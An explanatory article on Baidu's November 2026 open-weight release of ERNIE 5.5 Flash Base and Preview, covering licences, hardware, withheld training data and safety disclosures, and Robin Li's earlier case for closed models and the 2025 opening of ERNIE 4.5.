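# ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview and Baidu's turn toward open-weight releases

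## What did Baidu release in November 2026?

In November 2026, Baidu put ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, a large language model from its newest generation, online for anyone to download. Baidu is the Beijing company behind China's best-known search engine, and it has used the name ERNIE (Wenxin, 文心, in Chinese) for its language models since 2019. According to The Decoder, it was one of the first companies in the world to release a competitor to ChatGPT after OpenAI launched that chatbot in late 2022. For about two years, the public could use the models behind Baidu's chatbot only through the company's own apps and paid services. In 2024 Robin Li, who co-founded Baidu in 2000 and is its chief executive, argued that open models make little sense. Baidu first made ten models of its ERNIE 4.5 family available for anyone to download in mid-2025, a release covered in TechNode's *Baidu open sources ERNIE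 4.5 series models including multimodal MoE architecture* (2025).

Baidu put a set of weights online. Weights, or parameters, are the very large collection of numbers that makes up most of a language model. A computer adjusts them during training until the model predicts text well. They contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model and change it without asking the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. A closed model's weights stay on the owner's servers, and outsiders can use the model only through the owner's apps or through an API, an interface that lets their software send it requests, usually for a fee.

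### From base model to Preview

In November, Baidu published weights for two stages of the same model, nineteen days apart. Most of the confusion in the press coverage comes from treating the two releases as one.

Baidu released the earlier set, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, on 5 November. It is a base model, the result of pre-training, which is the longest and most expensive stage of training a language model. During pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of general text. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. A base model can continue a passage fluently, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions, follow instructions or carry out tasks. Baidu's release page for the model, *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), describes the weights as a snapshot from the end of pre-training on 33.5 trillion tokens, with no later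 training.

Few people want to use a model in that state as it is. Baidu aimed the release at developers who do their own further training. For example, a hospital group that wants a medical assistant could start from the Base and pay only for the medical training. Baidu also pitched the Base to researchers. If several teams apply different training methods to the same snapshot, the differences between the resulting models come from the methods.

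Baidu dated its announcement 5 November, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) covered the release that afternoon in *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) gives the release date as Friday, 6 November, which is one day late.

Baidu launched the Preview on 11 November. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) describes it as the first post-trained version of the Base. Post-training is the later, much shorter stage of training that turns a base model into an assistant, or into an agent that works through a task in many steps. Baidu focused the Preview's post-training on coding, agent work and office-style knowledge work. The Preview was closed at launch, so customers could send it requests through Qianfan, the cloud platform on which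 Baidu sells access to models, but nobody outside Baidu could have a copy. On launch day, the business news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported in *百度文心5.5 Flash Preview发布，总参数2800亿，支持100万token上下文* that the weights would be released on 25 November.

Baidu presented the model on 12 November at Baidu World, its annual technology conference, and released the weights on 24 November, a day ahead of schedule. Between those dates, Baidu sold access to the Preview, but no one could run it without Baidu. 爱范儿's *百度正式开源文心 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) lists two download sites, Hugging Face, the American platform on which most developers share models, and ModelScope, its Chinese counterpart, which Alibaba runs.

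### The model in outline

The Base and the Preview share an architecture and a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Both have 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active for any one token, because they use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes, but the total determines how much memory the model takes up, because any sub-network might be needed next. Baidu's *ERNIE-5.5-Flash* collection page on Hugging Face shows 286 billion parameters for each copy of the Base. The two per cent difference probably reflects what the platform's automatic count includes, and Baidu uses 280 billion throughout.

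The context window, the most tokens a model can take into account at once, is one million tokens (exactly 1,048,576 for the Preview). That is very roughly 750,000 English words, enough for several long novels or the source code of a sizeable program. For the Base, Baidu lists one million tokens as the length it supports for fine-tuning and use, but pre-training used stretches of only up to 128,000. Supporting a length is a weaker claim than training at that length, because a model may accept a million tokens without making equally good use of all of them.

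The Preview handles only text, although Baidu advertised it with 3D models and films. In one demonstration that TechNode describes, it turned architectural references into an editable 3D model by writing scripts for FreeCAD, a free design program that then built the geometry. In another, it wrote code for the 3D program Blender to lay out scenes and camera movements, and a separate video model produced the footage. *Ernie (Baidu)*, a page of setup recipes for the widely used language model software vLLM, also lists the Preview under text. The page lists an ERNIE 4.5 model that takes images under a multimodal heading.

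AI developers use "Flash" for a faster, cheaper model that ranks below their flagship, the most capable model they offer the public. Google popularized the name with Gemini Flash, and DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have since adopted it. The name therefore places ERNIE 5.5 Flash in the middle of the market, among the models companies use for high-volume routine work because the best models cost too much.

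### Two licences

The Preview and the Base come with different legal terms, and here much of the early coverage went wrong.

Baidu published the Preview under Apache 2.0, a licence that thousands of software projects use. Anyone may run the model, modify it, build it into a commercial product and redistribute it, free of charge and without registering with Baidu. Someone who redistributes the model has to include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. The licence also gives users permission under any Baidu patents that the model itself would infringe, but a user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses that permission. It grants no rights to Baidu's trademarks and provides no warranty.

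The Apache 2.0 license applies only to the Preview, and the Base has separate terms, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, identifies the Base's license as Baidu's own ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base Model License Agreement v1.0. Neither outlet describes the agreement's restrictions. TrustList had not read it in full and advises users to check its terms before any commercial use.

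That advice is sound, because agreements of this kind vary a great deal. Some differ little from a standard licence, but others contain terms that matter to a business. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for instance, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and it bound everyone else to a list of prohibited uses. These examples don't show what Baidu's clauses contain, but a company cannot assume that it has the same freedoms with the Base as with the Preview.

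"Open-weight" is the accurate term for the Base, and reports that call it "open source" are wrong, or at best loose. An open-source licence in the established sense lets anybody use the work for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition, keeps a list of licences that qualify. Apache 2.0 is on that list, but Baidu's own agreement, new that same week, is not a standard licence of this sort. ChinaTechNews wrote that Baidu had released the Base "under an open-source license". 智东西 used the Chinese equivalent, *kaiyuan* (开源), as did the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *百度开源最新基座模型文心5.5 Flash Base* (2026). The Chinese reports may mislead their readers less, because in ordinary industry talk *kaiyuan* often means only that the weights are available.

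"Open-weight" is also the safer term for the Preview. Its licence is undoubtedly open source, but in 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI systems, which also requires developers to provide the training code and detailed information about the training data. Few well-known models meet that definition.

Baidu's choice of licences is odd. It presented the Base as a common starting point that would spare other developers the cost of pre-training, yet released it under a bespoke agreement. The Preview, which is closer to a finished product and competes more directly with what Baidu sells on Qianfan, has the permissive licence. A developer who dislikes the Base agreement can start from the Preview instead, but Baidu's post-training has already shaped that model's behaviour. This is no loss for many commercial purposes and may even save effort, but it makes the Preview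 unsuitable for research that compares training methods.

| | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of training | End of pre-training | After post-training |
| On Qianfan's API | Not part of the release | 11 November 2026 |
| Weights online | 5 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
| Licence | Baidu's own agreement, v1.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Number formats | BF16, FP8 | BF16, FP8, FP4 |
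| Suited to | Further training by others | Direct use, or further training |

### What a downloader gets

A download consists mainly of the weights, which come in number formats that use different amounts of memory per parameter. BF16 uses sixteen bits and FP8 uses eight. FP4 uses four, at some risk to accuracy, since a four-bit number can take only sixteen values. (Formats of this kind limit the loss of accuracy by having small groups of parameters share a scaling factor.) The Base comes in BF16 and FP8. For the Preview, Baidu added FP4, according to Local Model Watch's *Baidu、280BのMoE言語モデル「ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview」公開* (2026), a summary by a Japanese site that follows models people can run on their own machines. The Preview's files use the safetensors format, which holds numbers and no executable code, so opening them cannot run a hidden program.

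The choice of format determines who can run the model. In the table below, the third column is calculated by simple multiplication, and the fourth gives the memory that the vLLM developers list for ERNIE 5.5 Flash. The figures in the fourth column are higher, presumably to leave room for the program's working data.

| Format | Bits per parameter | 280 billion parameters alone | Memory listed by vLLM |
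|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 560 GB | 688 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | 280 GB | 347 GB |
| FP4 | 4 | 140 GB | 200 GB |

A high-end graphics card for a home computer has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so even the smallest version is out of reach for nearly all hobbyists. A common type of data-centre server has eight processors with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in all. One such server can hold the FP8 version with room to spare but is slightly too small for the BF16 version. The FP4 version fits on four of the processors, so one server can hold two copies. In practice, companies, universities and cloud providers can use these weights directly. Everyone else benefits when a provider other than Baidu hosts the model and sells access to it.

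Model weights need software that can load them and answer requests. The two most common open programs for this are vLLM and SGLang, and neither can run a model with an unusual internal design until somebody writes support for it. Open models without that support tend to go unused for weeks. ERNIE 5.5 Flash has an unusual design, and Baidu arranged for the support in advance. For the Base, 智东西 lists a vLLM plug-in on Baidu's GitHub page and a guide in SGLang's documentation. The Preview ran on both programs from the day its weights came out, and vLLM now has a recipe for it from version 0.32.0 onwards.

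### What Baidu kept back

The training data is not among the downloads. 智东西's list of links for the Base includes two sets of weights, a technical article, the vLLM plug-in and the SGLang guide, but no dataset or training code. For the Preview, 爱范儿 mentions the weights and "accompanying resources", but not data. Baidu describes the data in general terms, saying it chose material for abilities that are hard to add later, such as understanding a whole code repository or a very long document.

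A description of the training data can't replace the data itself. Without the data, nobody outside Baidu can repeat the training, even with the money for it, or check directly whether the training text included questions from public tests, which would inflate the scores. Authors and publishers who suspect that Baidu used their work also have no list to check.

Baidu also withheld the training code, but it disclosed more about its methods. Its release page explains each component of the design, and it has published research papers on three of the less common ones. A well-funded competitor could learn a good deal from these. Much less is public about the post-training, but Baidu released the weights from both before and after it, so researchers can study some of its effects by giving both models the same task and comparing the results.

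Baidu also did not release a finished version of the model. "Preview" usually means that the developer still expects to revise a model, and neither TechNode nor 爱范儿 gives a date for the final version. The plain name "ERNIE-5.5-Flash" on the vLLM page is probably shorthand for the family rather than a sign that the final version is out, since the sizes listed there, 280 billion and 14 billion, fit both the Base and the Preview. Baidu's November announcements do not commit it to opening the final version. It could publish those weights too, or keep the improved model on Qianfan and leave only the earlier weights public.

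### Safety testing

Developers of leading models often publish safety test results with the model, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests or how much it could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Baidu's release page for the Base has no section on safety. Its seven headings are introduction, architecture, pre-training, evaluation, quick start, outlook and citation.

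The evidence for the Preview is less direct. Local Model Watch summarised the model card, the document that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face. The summary covers the licence, specifications, intended uses and hardware, and reproduces thirteen of the card's twenty benchmark results. All thirteen measure ability in coding, office work, agent tasks and reasoning, and none measures refusals or misuse. This suggests, but does not establish, that the card lacks safety information, because a site for people who run models at home has little reason to pass on a paragraph about safety, and the other seven benchmarks might include something relevant. Neither TechNode nor 爱范儿 mentions any safety results in reporting the release of the weights.

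The question matters more for an open model than for a closed one because the developer gives up most of its control. When a customer uses the Preview through Qianfan, Baidu can screen the requests, block an account or change the model overnight. It can do none of this to a copy in somebody else's data centre. The only safeguards in such a copy are those added by training. The Base should have few or none, because developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, which the Base has not had. The Preview may well refuse some requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further, and researchers have shown repeatedly with other open models that a small amount of extra training removes most refusals.

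Baidu also cannot take the weights back. It can delete its pages on Hugging Face and ModelScope, but existing copies will still work, and their owners can upload them elsewhere. The Preview's Apache 2.0 license also grants a perpetual, irrevocable copyright permission to anyone who follows its terms. If someone finds a serious flaw in the Preview next year, Baidu can fix the version on Qianfan and publish corrected weights, but companies that downloaded the old weights in November can choose whether to replace them.

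## Why did Baidu's founder argue for closed models?

Robin Li (Li Yanhong, 李彦宏) argued for closed models in a speech to Baidu's staff on 11 April 2024, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July, and in another talk to staff that Chinese media published on 11 September. Baidu was selling access to a closed ERNIE at the time, so he was also defending his own product, but his arguments should still be judged on their merits. His argument about hardware costs is largely right, though it supports sharing servers rather than keeping weights closed.

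### What Li actually said

The phrase "make little sense" comes from TechNode, which described the April remarks as an internal memo. The Chinese headline of Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed* uses the words 意义不大, roughly "of little significance" or "not much point". *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) is closer to the Chinese. The Chinese means that opening a model would not achieve much, which is milder than TechNode's wording, which makes it sound as if Li thought open models were irrational.

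The context fits the milder reading, because Li was explaining why Baidu had not opened ERNIE. *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, a machine-translated forum post by tidb狂热爱好者, reproduces a Chinese news report of the speech. According to the report, Baidu intensely debated whether to open the model when it launched its chatbot in March 2023, and decided against it because it expected the market to have several open models anyway. Li said one more from Baidu would not make much difference.

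TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* (2025) attributes a harsher phrase, "intellectual tax", to Li in July 2024. The Chinese is probably 智商税 ("IQ tax"), slang for money wasted on a product out of ignorance. Neither Sina's nor Yicai's report of the 4 July speech contains it, so Li may have said it on another occasion that month. Fu Sheng, who runs the software company Cheetah Mobile, used what is probably the same expression at the conference where Li gave the 4 July speech. TMTPost's *Cheetah Mobile CEO Calls Paid Closed Large Model as "Stupid Tax"* (2024) reports that he instead applied it to companies that pay for closed models when free ones would do.

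ChinaTechNews wrote in November 2026 that Li had repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap", but gave no date or occasion. The phrase does not appear in the 2024 reports by TechNode, Yicai, Sina or Wallstreetcn. It may be a mistranslation, perhaps of the same slang, so it is safer not to quote it as Li's.

### Were open models too small and untested?

In April, Li told staff that the open models on the market were mostly small and that nobody had proved them at large scale. This worry was reasonable because heavy use exposes faults that tests miss, and ERNIE had an enormous number of users through Baidu's search engine.

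He also distrusted the evidence that open models were catching up. In the September talk, which Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) prints as questions and answers, he said that developers guess what the public tests will ask and train for it. Two models can then score almost the same and be far apart in real work. He expected the gaps between models to widen. (TMTPost's *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* (2024) turned this into a forecast that Chinese models would fall further behind OpenAI's, but in the printed text Li was talking about models in general.)

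Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company 360, gave the best-known reply. Speaking at Harvard in April, he called the claim that open models are inferior "nonsense", according to Caixin Global's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024), and many people took this as an answer to Li. But he also conceded that open models had not reached the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, according to his company's summary, 360 Tech Engineering's *Key Takeaways from Zhou Hongyi’s Speech at the 27th Harvard China Forum*. He argued that a company could beat GPT-4 in one field by training an open model further on its own data for that field. He said 360 had done so in computer security, though the summary gives no test results.

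Fu made a similar concession in July. He thought closed models were somewhat better overall because their developers had spent more on them, but that open ones were good enough for many of his clients' needs. According to the AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin's article, Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, decided that closed models were too expensive and too risky for his work. By the end of 2023 he was running Alibaba's open Qwen-72B, which he found as accurate as the closed alternatives.

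In late July 2024, Meta published the weights of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. By September, Li had dropped his complaint about size and talked only about how few people used open models.

Li made a stronger claim at the World AI Conference. *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024) reports him as saying that a closed model beats an open one of similar size, so an open model needs more parameters to keep up, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. This may well have been true of the models on the market in mid-2024. But publishing a model's weights does not change what it can do, so any difference must come from which models developers choose to publish. In April, Li had suggested that a developer with a very strong model can use it to produce a smaller, cheaper one that is better than a small model trained from scratch, and the strongest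 models were closed. That advantage comes from owning the strong model, and the owner keeps it even if it gives the smaller one away.

Li's own example has the same weakness. He told the conference that the share of usable text in AI-assisted novel writing rose when Baidu moved from an open model to a lightweight one and then to ERNIE 4.0, its flagship. He gives no figures in the report of the speech, and the last step replaced a small model with a much larger one, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from closed weights and how much from size.

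### Can outsiders improve a model as they improve Linux?

Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, is the usual example of what openness can achieve. A programmer who finds a fault can read the code, fix it and send the fix to the maintainers. If they accept it, every user benefits.

Li's best technical argument was that none of this carries over to models. A file of weights contains billions of numbers with no explanation of them, and TechNode quoted him as saying it was hard to understand "why the parameters are the way they are." Outsiders can't find and correct a faulty line as they could in source code. They can train the model further, but that changes many numbers at once, and the developer has no simple way to combine a thousand outsiders' changes into the next version. Li noted that Meta encouraged people to contribute to Llama but still did most of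 the development itself.

In July he added that, in practice, a company modifying an open model ends up with a stand-alone copy. The copy doesn't improve when the developer releases a better version, so the company must repeat its training on the new version or fall behind. Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024) has the fullest report of this argument. Li also said that people who download a model get only its parameters and don't know what data it was trained on or in what proportions. Baidu's own 2026 release doesn't disclose this information either.

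Baidu's founder still favored closed models in November 2026. *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑* (刘, 2026) reports him telling the Baidu World conference that Baidu's engineers had once been keen on fine-tuning open models, but that their results soon fell behind when better models arrived.

The usual reply is that outsiders contribute in other ways. *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨* (2025), an article on open and closed development in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, argues that start-ups and universities can build on the same base in fields such as law, medical diagnosis and protein structure, and that a community finds and repairs flaws quickly when it can inspect a model. It cites a Linux Foundation report that vulnerabilities are fixed much faster in open models than in closed systems. That is probably most true of the software around a model, because a flaw in the program that loads the weights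 is in ordinary code that anyone can fix. The comparison with Linux is weak for the problems Li had in mind, which are false information or bad behavior learned in the weights.

Outsiders' methods do spread, however. If a university finds a better way to train an open model for long tasks, it can publish the method, and the developer can use it in its next model without using the university's weights. The head of model development at another Chinese company credited openness with much of the industry's rapid progress over the previous two years and thought Baidu's early refusal to open its models had brought both advantages and disadvantages (quoted in 李, 2026, *百度，站在十字路口*).

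The stand-alone copy is less of a problem than Li suggested. Repeating a fine-tuning run takes very little compute compared with pre-training. Companies that fine-tune a closed model through its owner's API often have to repeat the work too, because their changes apply to only one version of the model. Some users also want a model that stays the same. A hospital that has spent six months checking a model's answers, for example, may not want it upgraded automatically.

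In July and again in September, Li said open weights were valuable for teaching and research, since people who want to understand how a model works need to look inside one. For business, he thought closed models were better. These uses are hard to separate. According to Caixin's digest, Xue Dong, an associate professor at East China University of Science and Technology, considered the cost and privacy problems of closed models and then built a chatbot for psychological support on open models from Alibaba, Baichuan and a group that included SenseTime. The chatbot began as a university project and became a service for the public.

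### Do only closed models earn money?

"Being closed source allows us to make money," Li said in April, in TechNode's translation. He argued that only a company that makes money can attract computing power and talent. In his account, customers pay for the best model, and the developer spends the money on chips and researchers to make its next model better. A developer that gives its model away has to find the money elsewhere, and its rivals can sell the same model without having paid for the training.

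In September he added that a company wins if it always stays even six months ahead of its competitors, and that it might have 70% of the market while a rival has 20% or 10%. Li did not connect this to open weights, but publishing the weights of a leading model lets competitors catch up on the same day.

Alibaba had already shown another way to pay for models. Its cloud division opened the Qwen models partly to promote its cloud services, according to Caixin's digest. A developer who likes a free model needs somewhere to run it, and Alibaba rents out servers. Its ModelScope site offered more than 4,000 models and had 4.4 million developers by mid-2024. Meta paid for Llama out of its advertising business. Baidu had both a cloud and an advertising business, so it could have funded open models either way.

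Li's argument applies best to a company that has little to sell except its model, but it also has some force for the tech giants. Thorbecke (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, described Alibaba's retreat from openness in April 2026 and noted that ByteDance had always kept its models closed. If renting out servers reliably paid for ever more expensive models, Alibaba would have had less reason to retreat. But Li said that only closed models had a real business behind them, and Alibaba's cloud business was already a counterexample at the time.

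### The price of idle hardware

Li's most detailed argument was about the cost of serving a model, or running it to answer requests. He made it in April and developed it in September, when he said that closed models should be called "commercial models". Customers of a commercial model share its GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing. A company that downloads an open model has to provide its own GPUs, and Li asked how much of the time they would be busy.

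Suppose, using invented numbers, that a server costs $20 an hour to own and run. If it generates 20 million tokens an hour when fully busy, each million tokens costs $1. Most of the $20 pays for the chips, and the owner pays it even when no one sends requests. If each customer needs one million tokens an hour, the cost per customer depends on how many share the server.

| Customers sharing the server | Tokens written per hour | Share of capacity in use | Cost per million tokens |
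|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 5% | $20.00 |
| 5 | 5 million | 25% | $4.00 |
| 18 | 18 million | 90% | $1.11 |

The company on its own pays eighteen times as much per token as the companies that share the same model on the same machine. In practice the difference is often larger because demand is uneven. The company has to buy enough hardware for its busiest hour, and that hardware sits mostly idle at night. A provider with many customers can use one customer's quiet hours to serve another.

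Li said that Baidu kept the hardware for its ERNIE models more than 90% busy, a figure that outsiders could not check. He also cited the volume of use. Wallstreetcn's English text has customers calling ERNIE over 6 billion times a day, which is probably a mistranslation of 600 million. Sina's report from early July gives a little over 500 million, and Chinese counts large numbers in units of a hundred million, so translators often slip by a factor of ten. (Yicai's report of the July speech has a different error and turns the calls into users.)

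Li's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't depend on whether the weights are open or closed. A cloud company can download an open model, run it on the same server and sell access to the same eighteen customers, and its cost is also $1.11. Li was comparing a busy closed model with an idle open one. This objection could have been made at the time, because Baidu's development platform offered both open and closed models in mid-2024, according to Caixin's digest.

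Companies that host open-weight models even have some advantages. Li counted shared research costs among the benefits of a commercial model, but customers of a closed model pay those costs through its price, while the host of an open model gets the weights for free. Several hosts can also sell the same open model, so they have to compete on price. Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, reports research that found closed models cost users about six times as much on average. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and soon caught up. This is not quite a test of Li's claim, which concerned models of equal ability, but such a large price gap is hard to reconcile with it. Users still chose closed models about 80% of the time, so price clearly wasn't all they cared about.

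By November 2026, Baidu was itself pooling demand for other developers' models. 紫牛新闻's *百度世界2026发布多项AI成果，李彦宏：AI下一幕是“智能组织”* (2026) reports that Baidu's new exchange for buying and selling access to models handled more than 700 billion tokens a day from over a hundred supply sources within about a month of opening.

Li's warning holds for a company that runs a model on its own server and uses it lightly. With the numbers above, if a cloud charges $2 per million tokens, a private server is cheaper only when it generates more than 10 million tokens an hour, half its capacity. An investor quoted by Ang (2025) in *Fortune* similarly recommended experimenting with a closed model, then switching to an open one to reduce costs once use is large. Some companies do run their own models. The head of WPIC, which runs online shops in China for foreign brands, wrote in Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused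 AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises* that the company had downloaded Qwen and Kimi and trained them on 15 years of sales data. He objected to American closed models partly because their owners would have taken a share of every efficiency gain. A comparison of cost per token also leaves out privacy. Other users will pay for idle hardware because they don't want to send private data to another company, which was one of Xue's concerns.

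### Applications before models

Li held an older view that seems somewhat at odds with his defence of closed models. In November 2023, a month after Baidu launched ERNIE 4.0, he told a conference in Shenzhen that repeatedly building foundation models was "an enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*). Fortune China's *李彦宏:不断重复开发大模型是极大浪费* (2023) gives the fuller Chinese wording, in which he said the world needed a million AI applications but not a hundred large models. In July 2024 he said that a model without applications was worthless, whether open or closed. One of his examples was parcel delivery, where a language model had cut the time to process an order from over three minutes to 19 seconds.

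This view fits a closed policy if the model works like an operating system that its owner charges for, a comparison Li made in 2023. A few companies would own the large models, everyone else would build on them, and each successful application would bring the owner more paid requests. This required developers to trust that Baidu would not copy their best ideas, and the headline of Sina's April report includes a promise that Baidu would never take developers' livelihoods.

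The idea that the money is in applications supports an open policy equally well. The model is one of the costs of an application, so a company that sells applications or cloud services gains when models get cheaper. Google used similar reasoning when it gave Android to phone makers and earned its money from search and advertising on the phones. The choice depends on whether a company expects to earn more from access to the model or from what people do with it. In 2024, Li still expected Baidu to earn money from access to ERNIE.

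On its own, his complaint about waste favours open models. If a hundred companies each train a similar model from scratch, ninety-nine of them could have saved money by starting from a published one. Baidu made this argument to developers when it released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base in November 2026.

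## What made Baidu open ERNIE 4.5, and which later models stayed closed?

Robin Li changed his position in February 2025, five months after his last published defence of closed models, and credited DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek had published the weights of R1 under the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek said R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's advanced models and cost less to run.

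### Baidu's position after R1

Baidu's chatbot already had fewer users than two of its competitors in January 2025. RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025), which carries a Reuters report, cites the tracking site Aicpb.com for that month's users in mainland China: 78.6 million for ByteDance's Doubao, 33.7 million for DeepSeek and 13 million for Baidu's ERNIE Bot. DeepSeek had released R1 less than two weeks before the month ended.

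These figures show that a much smaller company had overtaken Baidu while giving away the model behind its product, which was hard to reconcile with Li's view that only closed models could support a business. They don't show that openness attracts users, since Doubao, the clear leader, ran on closed models, and most people who use a chatbot never think about its weights.

ERNIE also had not had a major upgrade since October 2023. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) cites a report by The Information that Apple had struggled to make Baidu's model work on iPhones and was considering other Chinese suppliers, Alibaba in particular. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3% in Hong Kong on 12 February before recovering, and Alibaba's rose by almost 8.5%.

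By mid-February, Baidu was selling access to DeepSeek's R1 and earlier V3 on Qianfan, and by mid-March it had built R1 into its search engine, according to Fortune (2025). Baidu's cloud customers could therefore choose between ERNIE, which only Baidu could supply, and DeepSeek's models, which they could also get elsewhere or run themselves.

### Li's explanation

Li told the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 11 February that if a company opens its technology, "a lot of people will be curious enough to try it", and the technology spreads much faster. The Standard, which printed Reuters' report, described this as an apparent softening of his stance. Li did not announce a change of policy, and he spent more of the conversation arguing that companies still had to invest heavily in computing power, even though DeepSeek had apparently managed with less.

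On 13 February, Baidu said that ERNIE Bot would be free from 1 April, about a year and a half after introducing paid versions. On 14 February, it said on WeChat that it would launch the ERNIE 4.5 series over the coming months and open it from 30 June. Baidu's shares fell 7% on 17 February. Some observers saw the free chatbot as an admission of defeat, which Dao Insights lists among the explanations for the fall. Others pointed to Li's absence from a meeting that day between President Xi Jinping and business leaders.

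Li gave his fullest explanation on 18 February, when a Citigroup analyst asked about the strategy on an investor call. According to the transcript, *BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, he said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption". He promised that ERNIE 4.5 would be Baidu's best model ever, and said Baidu could open it because it was confident of its technical lead. He gave a similar reason for making the chatbot free, saying this would let people compare ERNIE with its rivals without price being a barrier.

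Baidu's policy changed, but he did little to refute what he had said in 2024. He did not return to the cost of idle hardware or explain how a developer would pay for its next model after giving away the current one. He also repeated his older view that a model, open or closed, becomes valuable only when it solves real problems at scale.

Judging by Baidu's accounts, money was a less pressing concern than he had made it sound. Advertising brought in 17.9 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024, 65% of the revenue of Baidu's core business. The AI cloud division brought in 7.1 billion, about a quarter, and fees for access to ERNIE were only part of that. Advertising revenue had fallen 7% in a year while cloud revenue had grown 26%, so Baidu stood to gain more from new cloud customers than it would lose in model fees.

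An executive on the same call said that customers who first paid for API access to models tended to spend more on Baidu's other cloud services later. *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5* (Li Dan, 2025) attributes other remarks from the same answer to Dou Shen, the head of the cloud division. This pattern helps explain why Baidu wanted wider adoption, but it may not extend to open weights, because someone who downloads ERNIE can run it on Alibaba's cloud, while a customer who pays for API access on Qianfan is already on Baidu's.

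The timing and Li's own statements suggest that DeepSeek prompted the change, and no other event between September 2024 and February 2025 explains the reversal as well. But Baidu's chatbot was already unpopular by then. ByteDance, which had six times as many users, faced the same competitor and kept its models closed.

### What Baidu published on 30 June 2025

Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 and a separate reasoning model, X1, as closed models on 16 March. It made both free to chatbot users immediately, two weeks ahead of schedule. Baidu released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 on 30 June, the date it had promised.

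The release consisted of ten models, a base model and a post-trained version of each of five designs. "VL" in a model's name stands for vision-language and means that it takes images as well as text. The last column of the table gives the total downloads for all versions of each design, as shown in March 2026 on Baidu's Hugging Face collection page, *ERNIE 4.5*. These totals cover only the previous month.

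| Design | Total parameters | Active per token | Input | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-424B-A47B | 424 billion | 47 billion | Text and images | 234 |
| 300B-A47B | 300 billion | 47 billion | Text | 639 |
| VL-28B-A3B | 28 billion | 3 billion | Text and images | about 59,400 |
| 21B-A3B | 21 billion | 3 billion | Text | about 54,000 |
| 0.3B | 0.3 billion | All | Text | about 9,400 |

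Baidu released all ten ERNIE 4.5 models, including the base models, under Apache 2.0. It also published ERNIEKit, for training the models further, and FastDeploy, for running them on several kinds of processor. Both work with PaddlePaddle, Baidu's alternative to PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building neural networks.

The technical report released with the weights explains how the vision models share some parameters between text and images and reserve others for one or the other, so that training on images does less harm to their language ability. According to Baidu's *ERNIE 4.5* release notes, the company used 47% of its chips' theoretical computing power while training the largest language model. Some of that capacity always goes unused while chips wait for data from one another.

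Baidu described the models as "fully open source" in its project notes, but in the same sentence it specified pre-trained weights and the code for running them. It did not publish the training data. It also began selling API access to the models on Qianfan the day it released them, according to TMTPost's *Baidu Open-Sources Wenxin 4.5 Series Models*. Baidu again offered free weights alongside paid API access in November 2026.

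Baidu also measured the release against DeepSeek. It reported that its 300-billion-parameter base model beat DeepSeek-V3's base model on 22 of 28 benchmarks with less than half as many parameters. Baidu chose the benchmarks and ran the comparison itself. Its model also used more computation per token, with 47 billion active parameters to V3's 37 billion, and V3 was already six months old.

Although Baidu opened this generation more fully than any other, the collection leaves out X1, its main reasoning model, and ERNIE 4.5 Turbo, a cheaper version that Baidu sold through its API. Turbo may have been close to one of the open models, but Baidu published no weights under that name.

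### Did people use it?

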